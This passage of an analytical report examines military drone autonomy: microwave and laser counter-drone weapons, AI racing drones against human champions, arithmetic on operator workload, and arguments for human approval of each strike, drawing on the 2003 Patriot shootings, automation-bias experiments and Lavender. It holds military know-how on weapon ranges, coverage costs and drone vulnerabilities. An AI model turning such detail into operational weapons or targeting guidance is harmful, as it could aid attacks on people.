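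The fibre-optic test is the most relevant to drones without a radio link, but it involved a single drone. Epirus (2026) calls it the first known case of a weapon using electromagnetic interference to defeat a fibre-optic drone. The result is easy to believe, since a fibre replaces the radio and leaves the flight computer and motor controllers largely unchanged. An autonomous drone shouldn't be any tougher unless its maker has shielded it. It also carries an extra computer that could fail, but nobody seems to have published a test of such a weapon on an autonomous drone.

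Scoles's *The Pentagon is testing lasers and microwaves to stop drone swarms* describes the White Sands demonstration, in which operators fired an Army prototype based on Leonidas at 12 drones and all of them fell. It was a show for the defence secretary, so it may not have been a hard test. But at an earlier government event at Yuma in Arizona, weapons from Epirus, Leonardo DRS and Raytheon had varying degrees of success, according to Defense Daily's *In Recent DoD Counter-Drone Demo With HPM Systems*. The equipment has changed since then, but a company has less control over a government test of rival products than over its own demonstration.

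### Why armies have bought so few

The US Army has bought six Leonidas-based prototypes and currently plans to buy no more, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Army’s Indirect Fire Protection Capability System* (2026). The contract for the first four was worth $66.1 million, or about $16.5 million each. The Army wanted them to protect fixed or semi-fixed sites at short range against swarms of drones weighing up to about 55 pounds (25 kg), roughly an eighth of the weight of a Shahed.

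The US Army was also testing its own microwave weapon, Honey Badger, in June 2026, but Rozouvan (2026), in *US Army-developed HPM tested in June 2026, official says*, gives no results. In August the Marine Corps awarded Epirus $11 million for a vehicle-mounted version of Leonidas, according to Defense Magazine's *Microwave and Electromagnetic C-UAS Enter the Fight Against Swarms*. Scanlon (2026), in *Pentagon names 4 directed-energy weapons for counter-drone program at US bases*, reports that service members will operate Leonidas and three lasers for a year in a pilot at American bases. The Pentagon hasn't disclosed how many weapons it will deploy or what they will cost.

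Brigadier General Matt Ross, who runs the pilot, argues in DefenseScoop's *U.S. military to host directed energy ‘shoot-off’ amid governmentwide counter-drone push* that the science works but the military still has to learn how to use these weapons without disrupting a base. Lasers have already caused problems. In February 2026, according to Scoles, US border officials fired one at what may have been a party balloon without coordinating with the aviation authorities, who closed the airspace around El Paso. Two weeks later the military shot down a drone belonging to the border agency.

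The low cost of each shot may also be misleading. DE&S estimates that its weapon would cost pence to fire, but Ross told reporters he was sceptical of such figures on their own and gave the example of a system that costs $6 million to buy. It would have to destroy 3,000 drones to bring its purchase cost down to $2,000 per drone, about the price of a cheap interceptor drone. If the alternative were a $2 million missile, the system would have to destroy only three drones to match the missile's price. In September, a Pentagon official quoted by DefenseScoop (2026) complained of shooting down "$1,000 one-way attack drones with multi-million-dollar systems".

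Short range makes covering a city expensive. Militarnyi's *Leonidas* reports the manufacturer's claim that the weapon's second generation reaches up to 2 km, more than twice as far as the first. A circle with that radius covers 12.6 square kilometres. Even if the weapon worked on Shaheds, Kyiv would need at least 67 of the weapons to cover its roughly 840 square kilometres. A Shahed flying at 200 km/h would cross the 2 km to the weapon in 36 seconds.

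Some companies want to fly the microwave weapon to the drones instead. Lockheed Martin unveiled a reusable microwave interceptor in July 2026 and planned more tests. UAS Magazine's *Lockheed Martin unveils reusable high-power microwave drone interceptor at Farnborough* repeats the company's claim that it can disable more than 50 drones in one mission. Raytheon has built a microwave version of its Coyote interceptor, which was probably among the weapons at White Sands, according to Laser Wars' *Pentagon Demonstrates Laser Weapons for Hegseth*.

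No military seems to have reported using a microwave weapon against drones in combat. In April 2026, Tom Karako, a missile-defence specialist at CSIS, told DefenseScoop (2026) he suspected that two interceptors, Coyote and Merops, had destroyed most of the drones that US forces brought down in the Middle East. US Central Command would not give figures that could confirm this.

### How much of the defence is still electronic

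For now, stopping a drone that needs no link is mostly a physical job.

| Defence | Effect on a drone with no radio link | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Jamming the control link | None | The drone has no such link |
| Jamming or spoofing satellite navigation | Can send it off course if it relies on satellites | Camera navigation |
| Microwave weapon | Can disable it at short range | Shielding, price, nearby electronics |
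| Laser | Can blind or destroy it | Usually one target at a time, weather |
| Interceptor drone | Can destroy it | Needs early warning and often a radio link |
| Gun | Can destroy it | Short range, little time to aim |
| Net | Can stop it before it reaches the target | Protects only what it covers |

Nets and guns work regardless of the drone's radio or software, so they are a sensible last defence for a road or a gun position. Interceptor drones reach much farther and have a combat record, which microwave weapons lack. Even Epirus's chief executive, Andy Lowery, described his company's microwave weapon as a "final protective fires solution within a layered defense" in Defense Advancement's *High-Power Microwave Systems Delivered to U.S. Army*.

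The physical defences still depend on electronics to find the target. A soldier's handheld receiver cannot detect a drone that transmits no video, so the defenders need radar, microphones or cameras. The pilot of an interceptor usually needs a video link, so jamming can protect an attack drone that has no link of its own. Russia has tried to do this by fitting jammers to Shaheds. Such jamming gives interceptor makers the same reason as attack-drone makers to let software finish the flight.

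## Whether algorithms outpace human pilots

Jamming is one reason to let software finish a flight. Another common argument is that people are too slow. CSIS argued in July 2026 that human operators can't cope with the volume of data or the pace of decisions that drone warfare will demand. The argument could mean that software flies better than a pilot, decides faster, or lets one person run more drones, and any of these could be true without the others. The best evidence is about flying, and most of it comes from drone racing.

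### Racing against human champions

Drone racers fly fast quadcopters through a course of gates, wearing goggles that show the view from the drone's camera. FPV crews in Ukraine use much the same equipment and skills. The table lists the main contests between software and expert human pilots, including two with fighter aircraft.

| Contest | Set-up | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaDogfight, August 2020 | Simulated F-16 dogfights | Software won 5–0 |
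| Swift, 2022 | Indoor track, three human champions | Software won 15 of 25 races |
| Technology Innovation Institute, published 2025 | Indoor track with no external tracking | Human won |
| Abu Dhabi, April 2025 | Knockout races at an open competition | Software beat three human champions |
| Gripen E, May and June 2025 | Real fighter under software control, safety pilot on board | No score published |
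| Abu Dhabi, January 2026 | Best-of-nine final | Human won 5–4 |

Swift was the first autonomous drone system to beat human champions in real races. Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues trained its control software by trial and error in a simulator, then corrected the simulator with recordings from the real track (*Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*, 2023). Three champions had a week to practise on the same 75-metre, seven-gate course. Their drones matched Swift's in weight, shape and propulsion, and the first to finish three laps won.

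Swift's 15 wins in 25 races don't prove it was better than its opponents, because an evenly matched racer would win at least that many about one time in five. The lap times are better evidence, because the team recorded more than 300 laps for each contestant. Swift's laps were faster on average and varied less, and its best race time was half a second faster than any human's.

Only part of this advantage came from quick reactions. Swift took about 40 milliseconds to turn sensor data into a command, while expert pilots take 220 milliseconds on average, and it left the start 120 milliseconds before them. It also flew tighter turns. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that the software optimises over a longer stretch of track, whereas people plan about one gate ahead.

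Swift lost ten races, four by hitting the other drone, four by hitting a gate and only two by being slower. It had no information about its opponent, so it took the same risks whether it was ahead or behind. It also couldn't recover from a crash, which human pilots often can if the drone still works. A change in lighting could make its vision fail. The team had prepared it using a motion-capture system, whose cameras around the track measured the drone's exact position, but it raced without that system.

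Losing external tracking during preparation as well can make a large difference. In *On Your Own*, Bosello, Pinzarrone and colleagues (2025) tested an autonomous drone in an arena that never had external tracking. They gave the human pilots matching drones, with lead-filled replicas in place of the computer and camera. The human won head-to-head, with a best lap of 5.04 seconds against the autonomous drone's 5.60. They say their system can match professional pilots, which is generous given that its best lap took 11% longer.

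The organisers of the April 2025 Abu Dhabi competition kept conditions similar for everyone by supplying the drones, each with one forward camera and motion sensors, and banning external positioning aids. A team from Delft University of Technology won with MonoRace (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026). Its small neural network sent commands straight to the motors 500 times a second. The drone flew two laps through 11 gates with openings 1.5 metres wide and reached about 100 km/h.

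MonoRace finished its quarter-final in 17.18 seconds and its semi-final in 16.59, while no human posted a time under 19 seconds in the knockout rounds. But the official results list no finishing time for any of the three humans it beat, or for MonoRace in the final. This suggests that crashes decided those heats more than speed did. The team's own records show a trade-off between speed and safety. One of its fast controllers completed five of seven flights, while its slowest and most reliable completed 38 of 43.

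One fault the Delft team dealt with resembles electronic warfare, although it was accidental. Under hard acceleration, the drone's camera cable bent and picked up electrical interference from other onboard hardware, which corrupted many images. The drone could still finish the course with half its images corrupted, because the software rejected detections that didn't fit its expected position. When the interference corrupted 75% of the images, the drone flew more than 25 metres without a usable one and passed through one gate, then crashed into the next.

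A human had already won the next championship by the time *Science Robotics* published the Delft work in October 2026. The late publication can make the Delft result look like the latest, and DeGeurin (2026) also misdates the race to November 2025 in *An AI-racing drone beat the best humans and set a world record*.

In January 2026, the South Korean pilot MinChan Kim raced a drone from TII Racing, the Technology Innovation Institute's team. According to the organiser, A2RL, TII had set the fastest autonomous lap of the championship. The final was tied at four wins each when the drone hit a gate in the last heat and couldn't recover, giving Kim the win. Dajani (2026), in *Human edges AI in dramatic drone racing finale in Abu Dhabi*, writes that Kim had often let the drone lead in the early heats while he flew clean, controlled lines, an approach that succeeded when the drone crashed. Aaesha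 Al Shehhi, a researcher on the losing team, attributed the loss to the drone's inability to recover. She added that unfamiliar lighting and turbulence from a nearby drone could also disrupt it.

A 5–4 result doesn't show which side is better. Together, the races suggest that software is now at least as fast as the best humans on a clear track, but that humans still cope better when something goes wrong. This advantage matters less in war, because an attack drone doesn't have to survive impact and an army can accept two failures in seven flights from a drone that costs a few hundred dollars.

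Other differences favour the humans. The software in these races had a map of the course and knew what the gates looked like. MonoRace relies on gates being rectangular, while a person can fly through an unfamiliar shape without any training. The gates also stood clear of trees and vehicles. However, the pilots needed a working video link and would have lost immediately if someone had jammed it. The software needs no link, so it would have won even if it flew slowly.

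### From a simulator to a real fighter

AlphaDogfight was a contest run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and hosted by Johns Hopkins APL. According to APL, software from Heron Systems beat an experienced F-16 pilot in every round. An Air Force weapons-school graduate who co-hosted the event called the software's aim "superhuman". But he cautioned that it had perfect information about both aircraft, which a pilot never has in combat, Aviation Today (2020) reported. The contest tested manoeuvring and shooting, but not finding the enemy or working out what it was doing.

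In 2025, the Swedish manufacturer Saab and the defence company Helsing tested such software in a real aircraft, letting an AI system called Centaur fly a Gripen E fighter on three flights. By the companies' account, it manoeuvred for a long-range missile engagement and signalled to the pilot when to fire. A second, crewed Gripen played the opponent on the last flight. Without a score, the flights show that the software could do the job in the air, but not that it outperformed a pilot. They also show a workable division of labour, in which the software flew the aircraft and left firing to the pilot.

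### When a fraction of a second matters

Interceptor drones have the least time to react. If an interceptor flying at 270 km/h approaches a Shahed flying at 200 km/h head-on, they close at about 130 metres per second and meet 3.8 seconds after they are 500 metres apart. If the pilot takes 0.22 seconds to react and the video and control links add 0.13, the gap shrinks by about 45 metres during the total delay of 0.35 seconds. With Swift's delay of 0.04 seconds, it would shrink by about 5 metres.

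A good pilot aims ahead of a target that is flying straight, so the delay doesn't cause a 45-metre miss. It matters mainly when the target turns. A Shahed that starts a 1 g turn moves about 60 centimetres off its expected path in 0.35 seconds, and less than 1 centimetre in 0.04 seconds. An interceptor that is off by 60 centimetres may still hit a Shahed's wing, but it would probably miss a small quadcopter.

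The pilot can also gain time by attacking from behind. The same two aircraft then close at only 70 km/h, so the last 500 metres take about 26 seconds, and the aircraft close 7 metres during the delay. But an interceptor can't catch a jet-powered Shahed from behind if the Shahed is faster. It has to approach from ahead or from the side, which leaves less time and strengthens the case for automatic steering.

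This limit is physical, so neither training nor a larger crew can bring a person's reactions down to 40 milliseconds. But it applies to steering, not to choosing a target. A person can pick out the Shahed on radar or video well before the last 500 metres and leave the software to steer into it, which is how terminal guidance divides the work.

### When there are too many decisions

A mass attack causes a different problem. Suppose a defender sees 20 drones approaching from 3 km away at 50 metres per second. They will arrive in 60 seconds. If a person needs 5 seconds to approve each shot, one person can approve 12 shots in that time, so two people are enough for all 20 drones.

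In general, the number of people needed is the number of drones × seconds per decision × speed / detection distance, rounded up. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Case | Time for decisions | Approvals per person | People needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 drones seen at 3 km, 5 seconds per decision | 60 seconds | 12 | 2 |
| Each decision takes 15 seconds | 60 seconds | 4 | 5 |
| Interceptors need the last 30 seconds to reach the drones | 30 seconds | 6 | 4 |
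| Detection at only 1 km | 20 seconds | 4 | 5 |
| 200 drones | 60 seconds | 12 | 17 |

These numbers are manageable for an army. The last row is an extreme case, in which all 200 drones reach one place in the same minute. CSIS counts about 5,300 Shahed-type drones in Russia's attacks on Ukrainian cities in October 2025, or roughly 170 a day for the whole country. Approving shots at that rate mostly requires having enough trained people, dividing the targets among them, and detecting the drones early. Doubling the radar's range halves the number of people needed.

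Adding operators stops helping when the warning is very short. If a drone appears from behind a tree line 300 metres away at 50 metres per second, it arrives in 6 seconds. One person has time for a single 5-second decision, which leaves the gun or interceptor one second to act. If ten drones appear at once, ten people could in theory each approve one shot, but no vehicle carries ten people for this purpose. The crew would have to decide beforehand what the weapon may shoot at, then supervise it on the loop.

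The example also depends on 5 seconds being enough for a sound judgement. That may be enough time to confirm that a target is a Shahed, but it is much less likely to be enough to decide whether a man beside a van is a soldier, or to notice that two automated forces are escalating a clash that neither government wanted.

CSIS's claim about tempo is stronger for processing information. A person can't watch hundreds of video feeds, and Ukrainian software already identifies drones from their video in seconds instead of minutes. Software that finds and sorts possible targets can therefore save far more time than software that skips the final approval. CSIS gives no figures for how long approvals take in combat or how many attacks succeeded because approval came too late.

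Attackers usually have more time than defenders. A drone pilot who spots a truck 1 km away while flying at 60 km/h has a minute before impact. If the pilot spends 5 seconds looking for military markings, a truck driving at the same speed moves 83 metres and will often still be in the camera's view. The driver may reach cover in that time, but few attacks on vehicles depend on reacting within a fraction of a second.

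### How many drones one person can run

CSIS puts the usual crew for one FPV strike at three to six people. Each drone in the group has a pilot, and the crew also includes someone to watch the sensor and electronic warfare feeds, an engineer to prepare the payload, and a commander to decide on the attack. If one person fills each of these roles, software that does all the flying would replace only one of the four people.

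The larger saving would come from letting one pilot handle several drones in turn. The number of drones is roughly the flight time divided by the time each drone needs the pilot. An FPV drone flying 6 km at 60 km/h is in the air for six minutes. If finding and marking the target takes the pilot 30 seconds, one pilot could handle about 12 drones.

| What the software does | Pilot's time per flight | Drones per pilot |
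|---|---|---|
| Only keeps the drone stable | 6 minutes | 1 |
| Steers the last kilometre | 5 minutes | 1.2 |
| Flies the whole route, but the pilot finds and marks the target | 30 seconds | 12 |
| Flies the route and chooses the target | None | No fixed limit |

Terminal guidance barely changes the number, since it takes over only near the end of the flight. It saves no time if the pilot keeps watching in case the strike has to be cancelled. Most of the gain comes from automating the journey, which leaves the choice of target with a person. The calculation assumes that drones arrive one at a time and that each has a working link when the pilot needs it. If 12 drones reach their targets together, a single pilot can't mark them all.

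Automating the choice of target as well would save the pilot another 30 seconds per flight, but someone still has to prepare each drone. An engineer who needs five minutes per drone can send out 12 an hour, and a pilot would need only six minutes to mark targets for all 12. One pilot could therefore serve ten such engineers, so an army short of people would gain more from preparing drones faster than from automating the pilot's last task.

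Exercises that DARPA's OFFSET programme held until 2021 provide some evidence that one person can supervise large groups, as a single operator supervised more than 100 air and ground robots. The exercises took place around mock buildings, with no real enemy trying to break the communication links, and the operator gave orders to groups instead of examining what each robot detected. They therefore do not show that one person can make 100 careful decisions about targets.

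Flying together is also harder for the software than flying alone. In January 2026, the Abu Dhabi organisers launched four autonomous drones at once. Dajani reports that two clipped gates almost immediately, another spiralled off course, and only one completed the track. In April 2025, MonoRace flew into a slower drone it was about to lap, because it couldn't detect other aircraft. Drones over open fields have more room, but they lose much of it when they converge on the same target.

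### What pilot skill still decides

Ukrainian crews and instructors consider the pilot very important. For *Teaching the humans in the loop*, Matlack and Gill (2026) interviewed people from the armed forces, training organisations and drone manufacturers in Ukraine in the third quarter of 2025. They report a common estimate that up to 80% of a mission's success depends on the pilot's skill, experience and adaptability.

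The 80% figure is an opinion, and Matlack and Gill's reference for it leads to one anonymous interviewee from a manufacturer. Manufacturers have some interest in blaming pilots for failed missions. It is also unclear what 80% could mean, because the pilot and the equipment both have to work. If the link is jammed or the pilot can't fly the drone, the mission fails completely, no matter how good the rest is.

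Other evidence loosely fits the estimate. By CSIS's earlier figures, highly skilled FPV pilots succeed two to five times as often as ordinary ones. Besides steering, pilots choose a route behind hills, notice which frequencies are failing, recognise dummy vehicles and decide whether to wait. Matlack and Gill expect a drone built today to be vulnerable to new countermeasures within six months, so much of a crew's skill lies in adapting. Software can adapt too, but engineers have to see the problem and send out an update.

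Russia seems to agree that pilots will remain important. Matlack and Gill cite a plan to train 1.5 million drone operators by 2030, which would make little sense if the government expected software to replace them soon.

It is harder to say whether an expert pilot outperforms guidance software in combat. The hit rates CSIS reports favour the software, even over highly skilled pilots, but don't come from a controlled comparison. An expert could probably have beaten the "raw" machine vision that a Ukrainian manufacturer described in May 2025.

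An expert such as MinChan Kim is also a demanding comparison. One Ukrainian training centre gives new pilots five weeks, and manufacturers told Matlack and Gill that average recruits arrive with few technical skills. To be useful to such a recruit, software only has to hit a truck more often than the recruit would. It may well do that while remaining worse than an expert at hitting a tank's weak point or flying through a doorway.

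### Whether speed requires handing over the target

Software can make an aircraft fly faster while a person still chooses the target. The race organisers placed the gates, and the software only worked out how to get through them quickly. The Gripen's pilot kept the decision to fire. A drone can use the same kind of control software to reach a truck that a person has marked, and the marking doesn't reduce the drone's speed.

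Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, argue that criticism of one kind of military AI doesn't always transfer to another. They distinguish software that completes the last part of an attack from fully autonomous weapons and from swarms. Successes don't always transfer either. Flying through a 1.5-metre opening at 100 km/h is remarkable, but it is not evidence that a drone can tell an army truck from a bus.

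The argument from speed for letting a weapon choose its targets is strongest in close defence against drones that appear within a few hundred metres. These drones have nobody on board, so a mistake is more likely to destroy a friendly drone than to kill someone, provided that the weapon can't fire at crewed aircraft or at people behind the target. In an attack on ground targets, a person usually has time to choose, as long as the communications link works.

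## The case for a human decision before each strike

People who want a human to approve each strike give five main reasons. A person may be better than a machine at telling soldiers from civilians, can answer for a wrongful death, may be harder to fool with decoys, and can stop a clash between two automated forces from escalating. Many also think it is wrong in itself for a machine to decide to kill someone. All five reasons assume that the person actually makes the decision, so much of the case depends on how well people check the software's output.

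### Soldiers, civilians and people giving up

The law of war forbids deliberate attacks on civilians and on soldiers who are clearly surrendering or too badly wounded to fight. A uniform alone doesn't show whether a soldier may be attacked, because one who was a lawful target a minute ago may have dropped his rifle and raised his hands. In May 2023, a Russian soldier near Bakhmut signalled to a Ukrainian drone that he wanted to give up, and its crew spared him and led him to Ukrainian lines. Software that could only detect soldiers would not have recognized his surrender.

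Engineers could also train software to recognise surrender. A 2026 article in The Cove, the Australian Army's professional forum, describes an Australian proposal called "minimally-just autonomy", under which a weapon would at least have to be trained to recognise surrender signals and objects it should not attack. Such software might recognise a white flag but not a wounded man lying still, who looks much like a soldier hiding.

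A human in the loop protects civilians only if that person wants to protect them, and human pilots sometimes attack civilians knowingly. In 2025, a UN commission of inquiry concluded that Russian drone operators had deliberately attacked civilians in and around Kherson.

People who mean well also make terrible mistakes under stress. In 1988, the US warship Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026), the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew rejected that identification and relied on their own wrong judgement.

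### What a reviewer adds

Suppose software searches 1,000 vehicles, of which 20 are military. It finds 95% of the military vehicles and wrongly flags 2% of the rest, so it flags 19 military vehicles and about 20 civilian ones (2% of 980). If a drone attacked every flagged vehicle, about half the strikes would hit civilian vehicles despite the low error rates, because civilian vehicles outnumber military ones by 49 to 1.

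A reviewer who catches 90% of the civilian vehicles flagged by mistake leaves about 2 on the list, while one who catches 30% leaves about 14. Both reviewers are "in the loop" and would satisfy a rule that requires only human approval.

Reviewers can also reject real targets. Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, measured both kinds of error in a civilian task. They asked 801 untrained people to judge 12 pairs of faces each. Nine pairs showed different people whom a commercial face-recognition program could mistake for each other, and three showed the same person twice. The reviewers caught over 90% of the easier false matches and 79% of the hardest, but they accepted only 67% of the true matches. They may have leaned towards answering "different" because most of the pairs showed different people.

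The last row of the table applies the results for the hardest pairs of faces to the vehicles. Results for faces may not hold for trucks, so the row only illustrates how the two errors combine.

| Review | Civilian vehicles still flagged | Military vehicles still flagged | Share of strikes that hit military vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.6 | 19 | 49% |
| Catches 90% of false flags | 2.0 | 19 | 91% |
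| Catches 30% of false flags | 13.7 | 19 | 58% |
| Catches 79% of false flags, accepts 67% of real targets | 4.1 | 12.7 | 76% |

The cautious reviewer in the last row spares about 15 civilian vehicles and lets 6 military ones go. The opponents' best practical argument is that those six may carry ammunition or soldiers that kill someone the next day. A strict rule requiring human approval would also let an enemy protect every target by jamming the drone's link to its operator.

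Review time is a smaller problem in this example. Reviewing 39 flagged vehicles at 30 seconds each takes about 20 minutes, although a drone may not be able to wait even 30 seconds for a particular vehicle.

How much the reviewer adds also depends on the place. If 200 of the 1,000 vehicles were military, the same software would flag 190 of them and 16 civilian vehicles, so 92% of strikes would hit military vehicles even without review. The share could be higher still on a road that civilians have abandoned. Review prevents far more wrongful strikes in a town.

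Better software could replace some of the reviewer's work. If it wrongly flagged only 0.2% of civilian vehicles, about 2 would be on the list, as many as the good reviewer leaves. A person could still check those two, but they would probably be the hardest to recognise as civilian. Edakoth and colleagues found this pattern in face recognition. At stricter settings the programs made fewer false matches, but the share of those matches that reviewers missed more than doubled.

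### The Patriot shootings of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and then a US Navy F-18, killing three aircrew, although people were supervising the system both times.

In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator authorises the shot, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) draws on more than 35 years of work on the system as an Army psychologist. He warned in 1992 against using the automatic mode as the Army planned to, because the software handled unusual situations badly.

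The Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery classified it as an anti-radar missile, which the rules allowed the battery to fire on in self-defence. A British inquiry found that the crew had about a minute to decide, and that the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft if they had waited. But the Army had trained them to react quickly and trust the system. In the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing*, Philip Coyle, the Pentagon's former testing chief, pointed out that almost any aircraft over Iraq had to be American or British. A person could have taken this into account before firing, even if the software couldn't.

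Commanders then added a human check by putting the launchers on standby, so the system could track a target but not fire until somebody made a launcher ready. Soon afterwards, electromagnetic interference made a radar show a ballistic missile that didn't exist. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready", meaning only to prepare. The batteries below him were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's seeker found the F-18 instead of a missile.

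The second shooting illustrates the risk of adding approval steps to a system that its users don't fully understand. The officer either didn't know or had forgotten what his order would do.

The problem was worse because threats were rare, as in the vehicle example. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, counted 9 enemy missiles and about 41,000 coalition flights. Patriot's two wrongful shootings amounted to only about one per 20,000 flights, but by Hawley's count they were 2 of its 11 engagements.

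The Defense Science Board also found that the equipment for identifying friendly aircraft had performed very poorly and batteries often had little contact with the rest of the air defence. Another article in The Cove likewise finds no single cause for the loss of the Tornado. But the board recommended more operator control and blamed a largely automatic way of operating that suited heavy missile attacks better than the war the batteries were in. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* explains that the batteries had deployed to Iraq expecting such attacks.

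Patriot also engaged all nine missiles, as the Army had sent it to do, and none caused damage or deaths among coalition forces. The shootings are therefore good evidence against using an untrained or rushed reviewer, but weaker evidence against automation itself.

### Automation bias in experiments

Automation bias is over-trust in a machine's advice. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, measured it with simulated drone strikes. Participants saw eight aerial pictures for 0.65 seconds each, with a symbol on every picture marking either enemies or civilians. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to say whether it had been marked as enemies or civilians. A robot agreed or disagreed at random. Participants could then change their answer, and they chose whether to fire a missile.

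| Experiment | Participants | Answers reversed when the robot disagreed | Accuracy at first | Accuracy after the robot disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the laboratory | 135 | 58% | 72% | 54% |
| Online | 423 | 67% | 65% | 41% |

In the online experiment, people who heard the robot disagree ended up less accurate than a coin toss, even though it had told them that it could be wrong and that the decision was theirs.

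The participants weren't soldiers, and Holbrook and colleagues didn't model the task on real targeting. Participants couldn't check the answer once the symbol had gone, and they never learned whether the robot had been right. Under those conditions, it is reasonable to give weight to a second opinion. The results are most relevant to a pilot who glimpses a target through breaking video and has to rely on what the software reports.

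In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues had 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, identify aircraft as friendly or enemy from the shape of the wings and tail. The cadets had 7 or 10 seconds to answer, then received advice from an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer. The comparison group was 702 university-educated people of similar age from nine countries, who had done the same task in 2022.

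In the easier rounds, where participants could see all the features they needed, wrong AI advice led cadets to switch to the wrong answer about 8% of the time and civilians about 18%. These rates include people who were already wrong from the start. If participants were as accurate as in their practice rounds (77% for cadets, 52% for civilians), the rates among those who started with the right answer would be about 11% for cadets and 35% for civilians.

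The cadets' result is encouraging for human review. They also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser had supposedly been tested extensively as when it was still in testing, which is sensible. But the study can't show that military training caused the difference, and the cadets were not under fire.

Both experiments suggest that reviewers need their own evidence to check the software. A person who can compare the software's label with a clear picture of the truck may well correct a mistake, while one who sees only a box labelled "military vehicle" has little basis for doing so. Training, equipment and an organisation's habits also matter. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, traces over-reliance on automation to users, technical design and organisations.

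When software is very reliable, people may find its remaining errors harder to catch. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people missed more errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. A reviewer who has seen 200 correct flags in a row has little reason to expect the next one to mark a school bus as a target.

A broader finding also counts against human review. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana et al., 2026) cites an analysis of more than 100 studies in which people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. The losses came in decision tasks and where the AI was better than the person. Where it wasn't, combining them helped. But overall accuracy may be the wrong measure for a strike. A reviewer who wrongly rejects strikes on three enemy trucks and stops one on an ambulance makes the system less accurate, but many people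 would still want that reviewer.

### When approval is only nominal

Wilson and colleagues use the term "humanwashing" for calling a system "human in the loop" to make it sound safe without showing what the human does. They cite earlier research arguing that oversight rules can do harm by letting agencies adopt flawed software and avoid responsibility for the results.

Hawley saw something similar with Patriot. The Pentagon had long required "positive human control" of such systems without clearly defining it. In his experience, officials considered the requirement met if there was "a warm body at the system's control station". He concluded that a system with a poorly trained crew is fully automated in practice.

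The best-known recent dispute is about Lavender, software that Israel used in Gaza to help identify suspected militants. According to The Cove, the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, citing six unnamed intelligence officers, reported in 2024 that personnel approved the software's recommendations after about 20 seconds. The Israeli military called the report's figures baseless and described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence. Kahn and colleagues also think the claim that operators had only seconds was probably wrong, and that the system's use reflected the level of confidence commanders had chosen to accept.

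If Kahn and colleagues are right, the most important human decision came earlier, when somebody set the standard a name must meet. If that standard is loose, an officer can check a name carefully, follow the procedure perfectly and still approve the wrong person.

The American Maven Smart System, which helps find and identify targets, puts a different kind of pressure on reviewers. Kahn and colleagues report that 20 people in an Army corps used it to match the performance of a 2003 targeting cell of more than 2,000. If both groups handled the same number of targets, each person in the smaller one would answer for more than 100 times as many. Much of the old cell's work was probably collecting and passing on information, which software can do without weakening anyone's judgement. The time available for each decision matters more than staff size, but the comparison doesn't include it.

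A better test of a reviewer is how often they reject a target and how often those rejections are correct. An army could measure this by slipping pictures of known civilian vehicles into training exercises. If the reviewer approves them all, the review delays strikes without preventing mistaken ones.

### Someone to answer for a death

When a pilot kills a family in a car, investigators can ask what the pilot saw and why they fired. If software chose the car, the programmer, the manufacturer and the officer who launched the drone can each plausibly blame somebody else. The programmer never saw the road, the manufacturer may have delivered what the army ordered, and the officer didn't choose the victims.

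Defenders of autonomous weapons reply that whoever launched the drone is still responsible for what it does. An officer who orders artillery fire on a village answers for the deaths, even though nobody picked out each victim. Commanders also have duties under the law of war to prevent violations by their forces. On this view, the offence is launching a weapon whose behaviour you can't predict into a place full of civilians, even if software selected the car it hit.

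Approval doesn't always put the blame in the right place, either. The Cove describes a hypothetical officer who has 90 seconds to approve a target that an ally's software recommends with a confidence of 0.94. A legal adviser gets 30 of those seconds. The officer didn't build or review the software and can't fully audit it, but has to answer for the strike.

After the F-18 was lost, an Army board recommended a formal reprimand for the officer at battalion headquarters, because he could have aborted the interceptor in flight. Hawley thought this was unfair, since the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. Requiring a person to approve each strike guarantees that someone can be blamed for a death, but that person may have had little chance of preventing it.

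Human approval of each strike usually leaves better evidence. A court can judge the decision from a recording of what the pilot saw, whereas investigators in Zaporizhzhia had to work from wreckage.

### Decoys and deception

A thousand drones with the same software have the same blind spots. If an enemy finds a paint pattern that makes a wooden dummy look like a missile launcher, it may work on all of them until engineers notice and send out an update. Human pilots make different mistakes, and one who has wasted a drone on a dummy can warn the rest that evening. An enemy could also disguise a civilian vehicle as a target in order to blame the attacker for the deaths. The false missile track before the loss of the F-18 was an accident, but it shows how a false signal can lead a defence to fire on its own side.

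But decoys fool people too. The reviewer often sees the same picture as the software, and may see it less clearly if the video is poor. Suppose a dummy fools the software 80% of the time and would fool an independent reviewer 50% of the time. Since both must be fooled for a strike to go ahead, they would attack the dummy 40% of the time. If the reviewer defers to the software, they would attack it 80% of the time.

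A human reviewer helps most when they have information the software lacks, such as another drone's photograph of two men carrying the "launcher," which suggests it is a decoy. This argument for review is more about saving weapons than saving lives, since attacking a wooden launcher in an empty field usually wastes only a drone.

### Escalation between machines

Suppose two automated forces face each other across a ceasefire line, each programmed to return fire within two seconds. After a single false alarm, they could exchange 30 shots in a minute, before an officer on either side has found out what happened. If a human had to take 30 seconds to approve each shot, they would exchange only two in that minute.

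A person may also decide not to respond. In 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported that American nuclear missiles were on their way. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm, partly because he thought the United States was unlikely to start a real attack with so few missiles.

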